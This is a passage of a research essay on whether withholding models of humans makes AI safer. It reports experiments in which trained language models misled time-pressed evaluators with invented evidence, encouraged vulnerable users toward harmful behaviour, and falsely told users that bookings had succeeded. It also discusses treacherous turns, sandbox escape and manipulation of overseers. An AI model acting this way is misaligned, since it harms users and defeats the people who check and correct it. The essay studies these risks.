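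The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements. In all three setups, they approved more answers after training, although the models' correctness barely improved. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

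| Training reward | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model still invented evidence after training, but its inventions became more convincing. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong choice with made-up quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions. Its wrong programs often passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen in training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these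 programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The time limits were tight, however. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. The experiment is good evidence about hurried checking, but weaker evidence about experts who can take as long as they need.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This complicates the case for removing human models, because changing the reward greatly reduced the problem without any change to pre-training. Where developers can reward correctness directly, doing so may be an easier remedy than trying to keep human models out.

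Removing human verdicts from training is not enough, though. Automatic tests alone determined the programming model's reward, but the model still learned to mislead people because those tests had much the same gaps as the evaluators' own tests.

### Objections from the post's readers

One commenter on the post called its separation of real human values from modelled ones "pretty wrong". The commenter regards real human values as a theoretical abstraction that exists only as part of some model of people. The transit example makes the separation look easier than it is, because measures such as reliability and travel time don't depend on anyone's approval. Nobody has a similarly concise way to write down human values in general without referring to humans.

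This is a problem for the argument, because an audit by human approval is least necessary where such measures exist, as when a city can time its trains. But approval can still be wrong where there is no single measure. Steiner, who also treats human values as abstractions for describing people, judges a plan by how well it fits several perspectives on what they value. A plan could win approval now and still conflict with the preferences that people's behaviour implies. By that standard, inspectors of a transit system could check whether residents use it a year later, provided that nobody had selected the design to do well on that measure too.

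Another reader replied to the commenter that a system might not need to capture human values. If it only had to develop a powerful technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, people could use the time this gave them to work out the harder questions. That would limit the argument to tasks that people can specify without saying much about what they value.

Another comment proposes averaging over many models of human preference. Given a set of transit designs that people have approved or rejected, a learning system would estimate how probable each model is. A model of what people approve of would get a very high probability, but a model of what they actually want should also get a fairly high one, since the two mostly agree. The system would then choose the design with the best chance of being good across all the models. The commenter thinks an acceptable transit system matters more than an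 optimal one.

However, people's mistakes may follow a pattern. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a claim from the *List of Lethalities*, a well-known catalogue of reasons to expect advanced AI to go wrong, that human raters make regular and predictable errors. If so, more data will favour the model that has learned the errors. Suppose that 5 of 100 verdicts differ from what people actually want. A model of approval predicts all 100 with certainty, while a model of actual preferences gives each verdict a 5% chance of being a mistake. The data are then about 400 million times more probable under the approval model (1 / (0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵)), so an average weighted by probability would give the preference model almost no weight.

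The comment also suggests a more robust version, in which the system accepts only designs that every reasonable model rates as acceptable. None of the models has to match people's actual preferences, as long as at least one model rejects each design that those preferences would rule out. *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, from the Alignment Forum, similarly advises seeking "a diverse range of models that all seem to fit the data". It also includes a reply from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to a related idea, which is to train many models and raise the alarm if any of them reports a problem. Christiano broadly agreed, but warned that this works only if no model has been optimised to say something alarming or to differ for the sake of it. Under the comment's rule, a single model that rejected everything would block every design.

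Another comment suggests testing a system by deliberately distorting the approval it learns from. People might enter their preferences very quickly, or while drunk, and check later, when unhurried or sober, whether the result is acceptable. Programmers could also distort the data in code, which would let them try many kinds of error. If the system avoids outcomes that people's considered approval would reject, it may also cope with the gap between considered approval and actual preferences. To choose suitable distortions, the commenter asked how that gap could cause a catastrophe. One reply described a manipulative plan that wins the programmers' approval while giving the system control of more resources.

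The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues was close to a distortion test. Its two simple tests were a crude version of the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, and the full set showed that training had barely improved the programs. But a distortion test needs a better judgement to compare against, and it cannot reveal mistakes that people still make when sober and with plenty of time.

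## The arguments from manipulation, design errors and simulated minds

A system might do things that nobody asked for and that inspectors therefore wouldn't check, such as breaking into computers, hiding what it is doing or manipulating the people in charge. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that all of this is much easier with a good psychological model of people. They also worry that human models could make a programming error more harmful, and that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer or might develop goals of its own.

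### From predicting people to steering them

Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space is the set of all possible systems, arranged so that similar designs are close together. For example, a program might predict, for each of twenty emails, how likely a customer is to renew a subscription after reading it. Adding one line of code that sends the highest-scoring email would turn it into a program that steers customers.

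A commenter on the post thought this sounded like "magical thinking". Suppose a police analyst fits a simple statistical formula to past cases, so that detectives can spend their time on crimes they are likely to solve. The commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, this formula would be dangerously close to a program that tries to commit the perfect crime. The objection works for a formula that only gives a detective a number, but it is weaker for a system that already searches for ways to reach a goal, because such a system could use the prediction to decide what to do.

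In a recorded conversation with Shah two years later, Garrabrant gave "close" a different meaning. He still thought that a system that models people might slip into manipulating them, but he now worried mainly about whether an overseer who looks inside the system can tell modeling from manipulation. He said that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers to help them from one that does so to manipulate them.

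A system choosing steel for a bridge has no need to think about the engineer's patience, so any such thought is a warning sign. But if the system has to explain its choice, it must consider what the engineer knows and will find convincing, and it would have to consider the same things to mislead the engineer. A rule against all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulative ones, though enforcing even the simpler rule requires reliable tools for reading a network's internal activity. Garrabrant said that he now considered this argument the strongest reason to avoid human models, and that the 2019 post had left it out.

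Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a system's task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than humans would be safer if it did not know about them. It could not carry out a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers, without being able to predict them. His main objection was that a vastly more capable system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. Shah thought it could learn about people very quickly and then turn on them.

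How quickly a system could learn about people would depend partly on what it could observe. With internet access, it could read more about them than anyone could in a lifetime. In a sealed sandbox, it would have only what it could infer from the problems people set. A listener pointed out that the system might not need to know about humans at all, because it could attack whoever was running its sandbox knowing only that some agent was running it.

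Garrabrant replied that he did not want people to rely on such systems forever. He accepted that they would eventually have to take human values into account, and that his approach postpones this problem. On his account, withholding human models is a measure for the first very capable systems, and Shah's objection is a reason it could not be permanent.

### Training that finds the gullible

Wen and colleagues trained language models that learned to mislead evaluators in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to pick out the people easiest to exploit. They repeatedly trained a small safety-trained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

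In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Some users rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

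Targeting of this kind is hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). At that share, the trained chatbot also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed travel booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

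This is fairly good evidence that a model can use information about individuals against them. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual annotator and can only use tricks that work on average. The users were simulated, though, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce when such users exist, but not how common they are.

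### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If human models are a main source of the danger, a system that knows more about someone should be better at changing their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

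In some conversations the model also received the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it. In others it received up to nine further facts, such as age, gender and political party. This information made surprisingly little difference.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant, against none | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.59 |
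| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, for two open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. Some strategies based on psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more and explained 44% of the variation between the conditions. Many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

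These results suggest that chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of apparent evidence. But the reward model in the table is a model of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, much like the program that chooses among twenty emails. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average.

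The reward model's choices also increased the number of claims, so it may have learned little more than that people respond to longer lists of them. A crude human model can still be useful. The experiment varied the information the chatbots had about each participant, and all the chatbots had already learned about people in general from text. It therefore gives a reason to doubt that personal information matters much, but it doesn't show how persuasive a system without any human model would be.

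Other studies disagree about whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 had information about its opponents in debates. The odds that it would persuade them were 81.2% higher than for human debaters without such information, enough to raise a 50% chance to 64%. The persuader differed as well as the information, so the whole difference can't be attributed to personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and cites work suggesting that personality and moral values are more useful than demographic facts.

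*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of appeals for charitable donations, reports that messages tailored to the right reader raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Messages tailored to the wrong sort of reader consistently did worse than generic ones. Language models outperformed human writers at every level of personalisation, so they could write effective appeals without knowing anything about the individual reader.

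*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether persuasion depends on modelling someone's mind. In the game it describes, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like or dislike, such as the speed of AI development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Revealing two particular effects wins the target over, whereas revealing all of them leads the target to choose a different proposal. A persuader who isn't told what the target knows and values has to ask.

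At first, the target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only in response to facts. When the program's knowledge and values were hidden from the persuader, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, and humans succeeded 29% of the time. When the persuader could see them, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and humans 22%. In the hidden condition, o3 asked fewer questions than humans and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 per game, against 2.5).

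The results changed when people played the target, following assigned values and earning a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. Even with this information hidden, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, up from 6%, compared with 34% for human persuaders. With only 43 and 44 games in the two groups, the gap between o3 and human persuaders could be chance, but o3's improvement is far too large for that. o3 again did better than human persuaders in a third experiment, where the people playing the target used their own values.

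Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people without the kind of theory of mind needed to plan how to change their beliefs. It might rely on rhetoric, or on learned associations between what people say and how they behave. They also suggest other reasons o3 may have failed against the program, including difficulty with long plans and with such an unhelpful partner. People may have told o3 more than the program did.

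Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found more planning ability in another model, GPT-5. They asked six models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without talking to anyone. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting.

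All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one, because people showed the same pattern and creating a false belief is harder, since the planner has to control what the character doesn't see. The characters' beliefs also followed directly from events that the models controlled, so GPT-5 never had to discover what someone already believed, the task o3 had failed.

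The experiments support a modest version of the manipulation argument. Current systems can persuade people using general knowledge of what tends to convince them, and detailed knowledge of an individual often adds little. But this general knowledge is still a human model in the statistical sense. A designer who removed only theory of mind, or only personal information, might leave most of a system's persuasive power intact. None of these experiments compared systems with and without human models, and o3 and GPT-5 are well behind the models of late 2026.

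### When the design is slightly wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant expect that developers might build their first very capable system slightly wrong, because of confusion or ordinary programming mistakes, so they would like every design close to the intended one to be safe too. A bug can change how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and they think the very worst outcomes are more likely if the system knows what people want. Their toy example is a reversed sign in a system's objective. A puzzle-solving system with this fault would avoid solving puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences would try to thwart those preferences.

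Later that year, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described a real case. The researchers were training a language model with 774 million parameters to continue passages in a positive tone. It learned from people who compared four possible continuations and picked the best. In simplified form, the training was meant to maximise

r − βK,

where r is the predicted human rating, K measures how far the model has drifted from the text it originally produced, and β sets how much the drift counts. The penalty keeps the text readable while the model looks for higher ratings.

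While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model's objective was then in effect −r − βK, which rewarded low ratings while keeping the English natural. The people rating the text had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit passages, so the model soon wrote only those. The researchers were asleep during training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished.

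OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The ratings showed what people least wanted to read, and the bug made that the training target. The same mistake in a Go program would have produced a program that played to lose. The episode is good evidence that such an error can happen, but little evidence of how likely one would be in a more dangerous system. Anyone who read the output would have noticed this error, and OpenAI suggested a simple safeguard modelled on the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line. With something similar, any of the human raters could have stopped the training.

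### Near misses and threats

Brian Tomasik discusses such errors in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He calls an AI a "near miss" if it almost has human values but is wrong in a disastrous way. One of his everyday examples comes from the 2016 American presidential election. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign asked whether a warning email from Google was real, and a colleague who meant to write "illegitimate" wrote "legitimate". Attackers then got into the account of the campaign's chairman, whereas a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

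Tomasik's extreme case is an AI that has a perfect description of human values, but with the sign reversed. In a less extreme case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. He expects much less suffering per mind in the second case, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering.

A rough calculation shows why even a very unlikely reversal worries him. If the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain, a perfect AI could prevent only that millionth, whereas an AI whose goal had its sign reversed would create nearly all the rest. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, giving an AI this goal would do more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal were greater than about one in a million.

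The usual comparison is with a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, regardless of the effect on people. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in the comments on the 2019 post that such an AI would typically fail by causing human extinction. An AI that tries to maximise something like happiness is more likely to produce something like torture, because its goal concerns human brains. Training a system without human data would make its goals more likely to resemble the paperclip maximiser's, and so reduce the risk of the worst outcomes.

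In *All of Tobias_Baumann's Comments + Replies*, Baumann accepts that restricting what early systems know could be a promising strategy, but he is not convinced that an indifferent system carries less risk of extreme suffering. He argues that a paperclip maximiser would readily threaten to cause suffering if this helped it get its way, while a near miss might still be compassionate enough to refrain. Tomasik, whose essay benefited from Baumann's criticism, has similar doubts about his own argument, because an indifferent AI might run simulations of people or animals in terrible pain if it found them useful. He says he has no firm opinion.

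No data could settle this, because the answer depends on which failures are most likely in systems nobody has built. One reader of the 2019 post thought errors as bad as either of these were implausible. If the main worry is a reversed sign, developers could withhold much less than a whole human model. They could give every terrible outcome the same label, so that the system never learns which ones people consider worse than death. In OpenAI's case, the company told its raters to give one type of text especially low scores, and the reversed model learned to produce it.

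A system that accurately represents human values and cares about them would also be a target for threats. Kumar and Garrabrant fear that others could extort it by threatening to do what people most dread. Baumann considers this a serious risk but not a bug, since anyone with goals can face threats against those goals. A system without human values, such as a paperclip maximiser, could still be threatened, but an attacker would threaten its paperclips and have no reason to threaten people.

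Researchers have also considered giving a system a decoy, a harmless event that it would regard as worse than anything else, such as a certain meaningless code appearing on a piece of paper. Attackers would then threaten to write the code, and if an error reversed the sign of the system's values, the system would fill the universe with paper. However, the system might remove the decoy from its own values, because nobody would then have any reason to write the code.

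The system itself could also make threats. Baumann doubts that an AI with human-level general intelligence could know too little about people to threaten them effectively. Bensinger replies that the label "human-level" doesn't matter. He has in mind a system that reasons well enough to be useful in areas such as physics and software engineering, even if it can't match people at everything.

### Minds inside the model

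Arbital's behaviourist genie is meant partly to avoid mindcrime, or harm to simulated beings, and Kumar and Garrabrant count mindcrime as a reason to be cautious about human models. They reason that humans matter morally because of certain properties, and that a model of a human may share them. A system that tested a thousand plans by simulating how someone would react to each might then create and discard a thousand beings whose interests count. They claim only that this seems more likely with human models than without them. They note that this argument relies more heavily than their arguments about audits and bugs on the assumption that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something like a human.

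That assumption is doubtful for most of the human models in use. A video recommender, for instance, need not reproduce anything that goes on in its users' heads. The risk presumably grows with the model's detail, so it is a reason to limit detail but not necessarily to withhold human models altogether. Arbital likewise allows the genie a class of human models that are clearly not sapient.

Excluding models of humans would not rule out mindcrime either, because other animals can suffer. A biology system with no human models might still simulate an animal's brain. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's admittedly crude estimate on Reducing Suffering, simulating 28 cows might take about as much computation as simulating one human.

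Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human models could lead to unexpected agents, meaning parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. People choose actions for their expected results, and one way to predict such a choice is to reason the same way. A program that has to predict a chess master's moves, for example, may do best by searching for good moves itself. Training a system to predict people well may likewise produce a component that makes plans, whose goals might not be the ones the developers wanted.

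They give this argument little weight. They say that modelling human preferences must make such components more likely, but they think the increase is small. Hubinger gave the same idea more importance in his case for STEM AI. In the later conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said he expected systems to contain internal processes that search for ways to reach a goal, in tangled code that nobody understands. If he is right, a system trained only on physics could develop such processes too.

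## How far a system can get without knowing about people

Withholding human models would be a poor safety measure if it made a system useless. Several systems that learned almost nothing about people have outperformed human champions' methods, or every earlier program, at particular tasks. But each does only one kind of task, and the general-purpose systems that lead in mathematics in late 2026 learned from human text.

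### Learning from rules and data about nature

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. The program starts with a neural network whose settings are random. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win. Before each move in training, the program uses the network to explore 800 simulated lines of play, and this search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

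(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win, and the second shrinks as its first guesses about good moves get closer to what the search found. A small third term stops the network's settings from growing too large. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better games to learn from.

AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and nothing in that procedure refers to a person. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions by features grandmasters had helped to design. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi, it won 90 games out of 100 against the champion program Elmo.

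Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge they supplied to AlphaZero. They gave it the rules of each game, which people had invented, and a network whose structure matched the grid of the board. They used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it experimented, and they stopped very long games at a limit based on the usual length of a game.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but it independently discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often. Someone trying to guess a grandmaster's next move would get some help from AlphaZero, because both look for good moves. In the same way, any system that is good at a task can partly predict people who are good at it. But AlphaZero could not learn from its own games which mistakes people tend to make, and a system would need to know that to deceive an inspector.

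AlphaZero's method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. The method also needs a perfect simulator, one that gives the exact result of any move and the winner of each game. No such simulator exists for the effects of a new drug.

Plane geometry also has fixed rules. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, in which a program derives every fact it can from a diagram by applying set rules, and a small neural network suggests points to add when the program gets stuck. For example, adding the midpoint of the base helps to prove that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

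The network is a language model only in the sense that it predicts the next symbol. Its vocabulary has 757 entries, and its training data contained no proofs or problems written by people. Trinh and colleagues instead used computers to generate nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions. The deduction program worked out what followed from each set, then traced each conclusion back to the conditions it depended on. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs needed a point that the theorem did not mention, and the network learned to suggest such points.

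Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The deduction program solved 14 alone and 18 with rules of thumb that people had written for adding points to the diagram. With the network, it solved 25, close to the average gold medallist, whose marks correspond to about 26.

People still contributed the deduction rules and a list of ways to construct points. The list included ready-made ideas such as the centroid of a triangle, and Trinh and colleagues think this is why the random process rediscovered some well-known theorems. People also had to translate each contest problem into the system's notation, which could express only 75% of the Olympiad's geometry problems.

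AlphaFold had no set of rules to practise with, so it learned from measured protein structures. According to *Structural biology*, its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, which then held more than 170,000 structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that the developers also used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins. They then trained a new network on the predictions with the highest confidence scores, together with the measured structures, which made it considerably more accurate.

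*AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* recounts that AlphaFold 2 beat other methods by a significant margin in CASP14, one round of a regular test of protein structure prediction. DeepMind and its partners have since published about 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand for every one in the original training data. Some critics complain that AlphaFold relies on statistics about proteins instead of first principles. People contributed a lot to the system, since scientists had measured the structures and the designers used what they knew about protein physics and biology, but almost none of this was information about people.

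All three systems had plenty of material to learn from, and their developers could score an answer without asking for anyone's opinion. Many fields lack enough material, a way to score answers like this, or both. Trinh and colleagues say that using AlphaGeometry's method in another field would require a computer representation of the field's objects, a way to generate random starting conditions, a program that reasons about them, and a way to trace the program's conclusions back to those conditions. They expect this to be difficult in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and harder still outside mathematics.

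Garrabrant has suggested that much of science might be put into this form. In his conversation with Shah, he imagined a system that becomes very good at problems a computer could solve by brute force with unlimited time, such as Go or differential equations. People might then turn a practical task, such as building a quantum computer, into problems of this kind, with a physics simulation in place of the rules of a game. Garrabrant called this "super hard" and did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

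### What human text adds

Geometry is one of the few fields in which researchers have compared the two routes. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes two networks of 3.3 billion parameters, both trained on artificial proofs. One learned only from those proofs, while the other began as a version of Gemini, Google's family of general language models, that had already been trained on public mathematics datasets.

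The network pre-trained on human mathematics started ahead, but after 200 billion tokens of artificial data, the two networks had the same error rate on the training task and solved about as many Olympiad problems. Pre-training still had some value, because the two networks suggested slightly different points and the full system did better with both. Gemini also correctly translated 33 of 44 problems into the system's notation.

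This is good evidence that a network can reach a high level in geometry without human text. It is weaker evidence about other subjects, where artificial proofs are harder to make. The pre-trained network had learned from mathematics datasets, so the comparison doesn't show what novels or discussion forums might add.

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a contrasting system, InternGeometry, which is a general language model that reasons in ordinary language. It proposes a new point or an intermediate claim, sends it to a deduction program, reads the response and tries again, up to 200 times per attempt. Its training began with about 7,000 examples based on existing problems. It then practised on about 6,000 computer-generated problems, which the researchers adjusted to be neither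 too easy nor too hard. An automatic rule rewarded only the useful steps in a completed proof.

The table compares the systems on 50 Olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. The average gold medallist would score 40.9.

| System | What its networks had learned before geometry | Geometry training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Nothing | 100 million | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Nothing in some networks, mathematics datasets in others | About 300 million | 42 |
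| InternGeometry | What a general language model knows | 13,000 | 44 |

InternGeometry needed 0.004% as many geometry examples as AlphaGeometry2. That figure excludes the text its underlying language model was already trained on, so it measures only the new data a developer must supply. The gap between 42 and 44 means little, because InternGeometry had up to 256 attempts at each problem, and most of the problems it failed to solve require calculations that its deduction program cannot express. In geometry, then, training on human text greatly reduced the new data needed to reach a level that AlphaGeometry2 had already reached mostly without such text.

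### Practice after a human start

AlphaProof is the best-documented mixture of the two routes. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A network suggests the next step and estimates how many more are needed, and a search follows the most promising lines. The system loses one point for each step, so it learns to favor short proofs.

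A chess program can reach every position it needs to practise by starting each game from the same position. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of statements to prove, which its developers got from people. A model based on Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean problems. AlphaProof's network had already learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean.

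At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. Some asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

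It is hard to say how much of this depended on the human material. AlphaProof improved steadily during reinforcement learning, with feedback from the Lean checker rather than people. For the hardest problems, it also practised on computer-generated variations, such as simpler or more general versions. With enough of this extra practice, it solved 58.3% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry, compared with 43.7% after a long search without it. Hubert and colleagues also point out that a badly translated problem is still useful, because the system can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This suggests that the human problems may have mattered mainly for their variety, which a computer might be able to provide.

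However, Hubert and colleagues call the early training on code and mathematical text "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs. The complete system also used Gemini, a general language model with a great deal of information about people, as a translator. A developer could keep the translator separate and show the prover only Lean statements. This would restrict what the prover learned, but the system as a whole would still include a model of humans.

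David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and AlphaProof, wants AI to rely much less on human data. In a 2025 essay, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems will come to learn mostly from their own experience, because imitating people can't take them far beyond what people already know. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

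A training method that uses no human examples may still start from a model trained on many. In Absolute Zero, another project from 2025, a language model generates programming tasks and learns by solving them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The "zero" means that this last stage uses no human-written tasks, but the underlying models had already learned from human text. Like AlphaProof and InternGeometry, Absolute Zero shows that practice without human judges can improve a system that has already learned a lot. None of the three shows that practice alone could have produced the same general ability.

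### The route that won

Hubinger wrote in 2020 that whether STEM AI could compete would depend on how hard science was for machine learning compared with other fields, such as language. He left the question open, and for some years specialised systems looked strong. In the AlphaGeometry2 team's tests in early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved none of 50 geometry problems. Since then, progress in language models has led to progress in mathematics.

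In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

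These results show that a system that learned from human text can go well beyond what the text contains, which is evidence against the idea that human data confines a system to human ability. But a headline such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) leaves out Alpöge's part. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Such collaboration depends on understanding what a colleague means, which would be difficult for a system that can't model humans.

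The proof doesn't show that modeling humans was necessary. Claude learned from mathematical writing and from writing about everything else, and nobody knows how much its mathematical ability depends on the latter. A developer could keep the textbooks and leave out the novels, roughly as AlphaProof's developers did when they trained its network on code and mathematical text. To show that general systems need human text, someone would have to put comparable effort into building one without it and fail. Developers have had little commercial reason to try, because training on text was already working.

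### Learning to reason from people

Shah expected something like this outcome. He accepted that systems such as AlphaFold could do without human examples, but he told Garrabrant that he would probably bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without them. Developers would instead need something like evolution, trying enormous numbers of ways of reasoning and keeping those that worked. Shah thought learning from people was so much easier that it would probably be the best approach in most cases.

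Garrabrant replied that designers could start from what people have worked out about good decisions, without giving the system data about how people behave. He doubted that the way people actually make decisions is a much better guide than their ideas about how decisions should be made. Shah agreed that every principle the designers could supply would speed up the search, but he thought human examples would help far more. Neither was very confident about how much there is to learn from people.

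The geometry results partly support both Shah and Garrabrant. InternGeometry used 13,000 examples and AlphaGeometry2 used 300 million, which fits Shah's view that a system that has learned from people needs far less new training. The two Gemini-sized networks ended up performing equally well, which fits Garrabrant's view that the advantage needn't last. But computers can produce millions of correct geometry proofs to train on. Most of science has no comparable source of data, and a single experiment can take months. In those fields, learning from human text is likely to save much more training, and Shah's position is stronger.

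Garrabrant also accepted that the evolutionary route has a safety risk, because a way of reasoning that emerged from a vast search could be alien and hard for people to understand. He thought this was a different kind of risk from manipulation, and was not sure which was worse.

### Traces of people in the data

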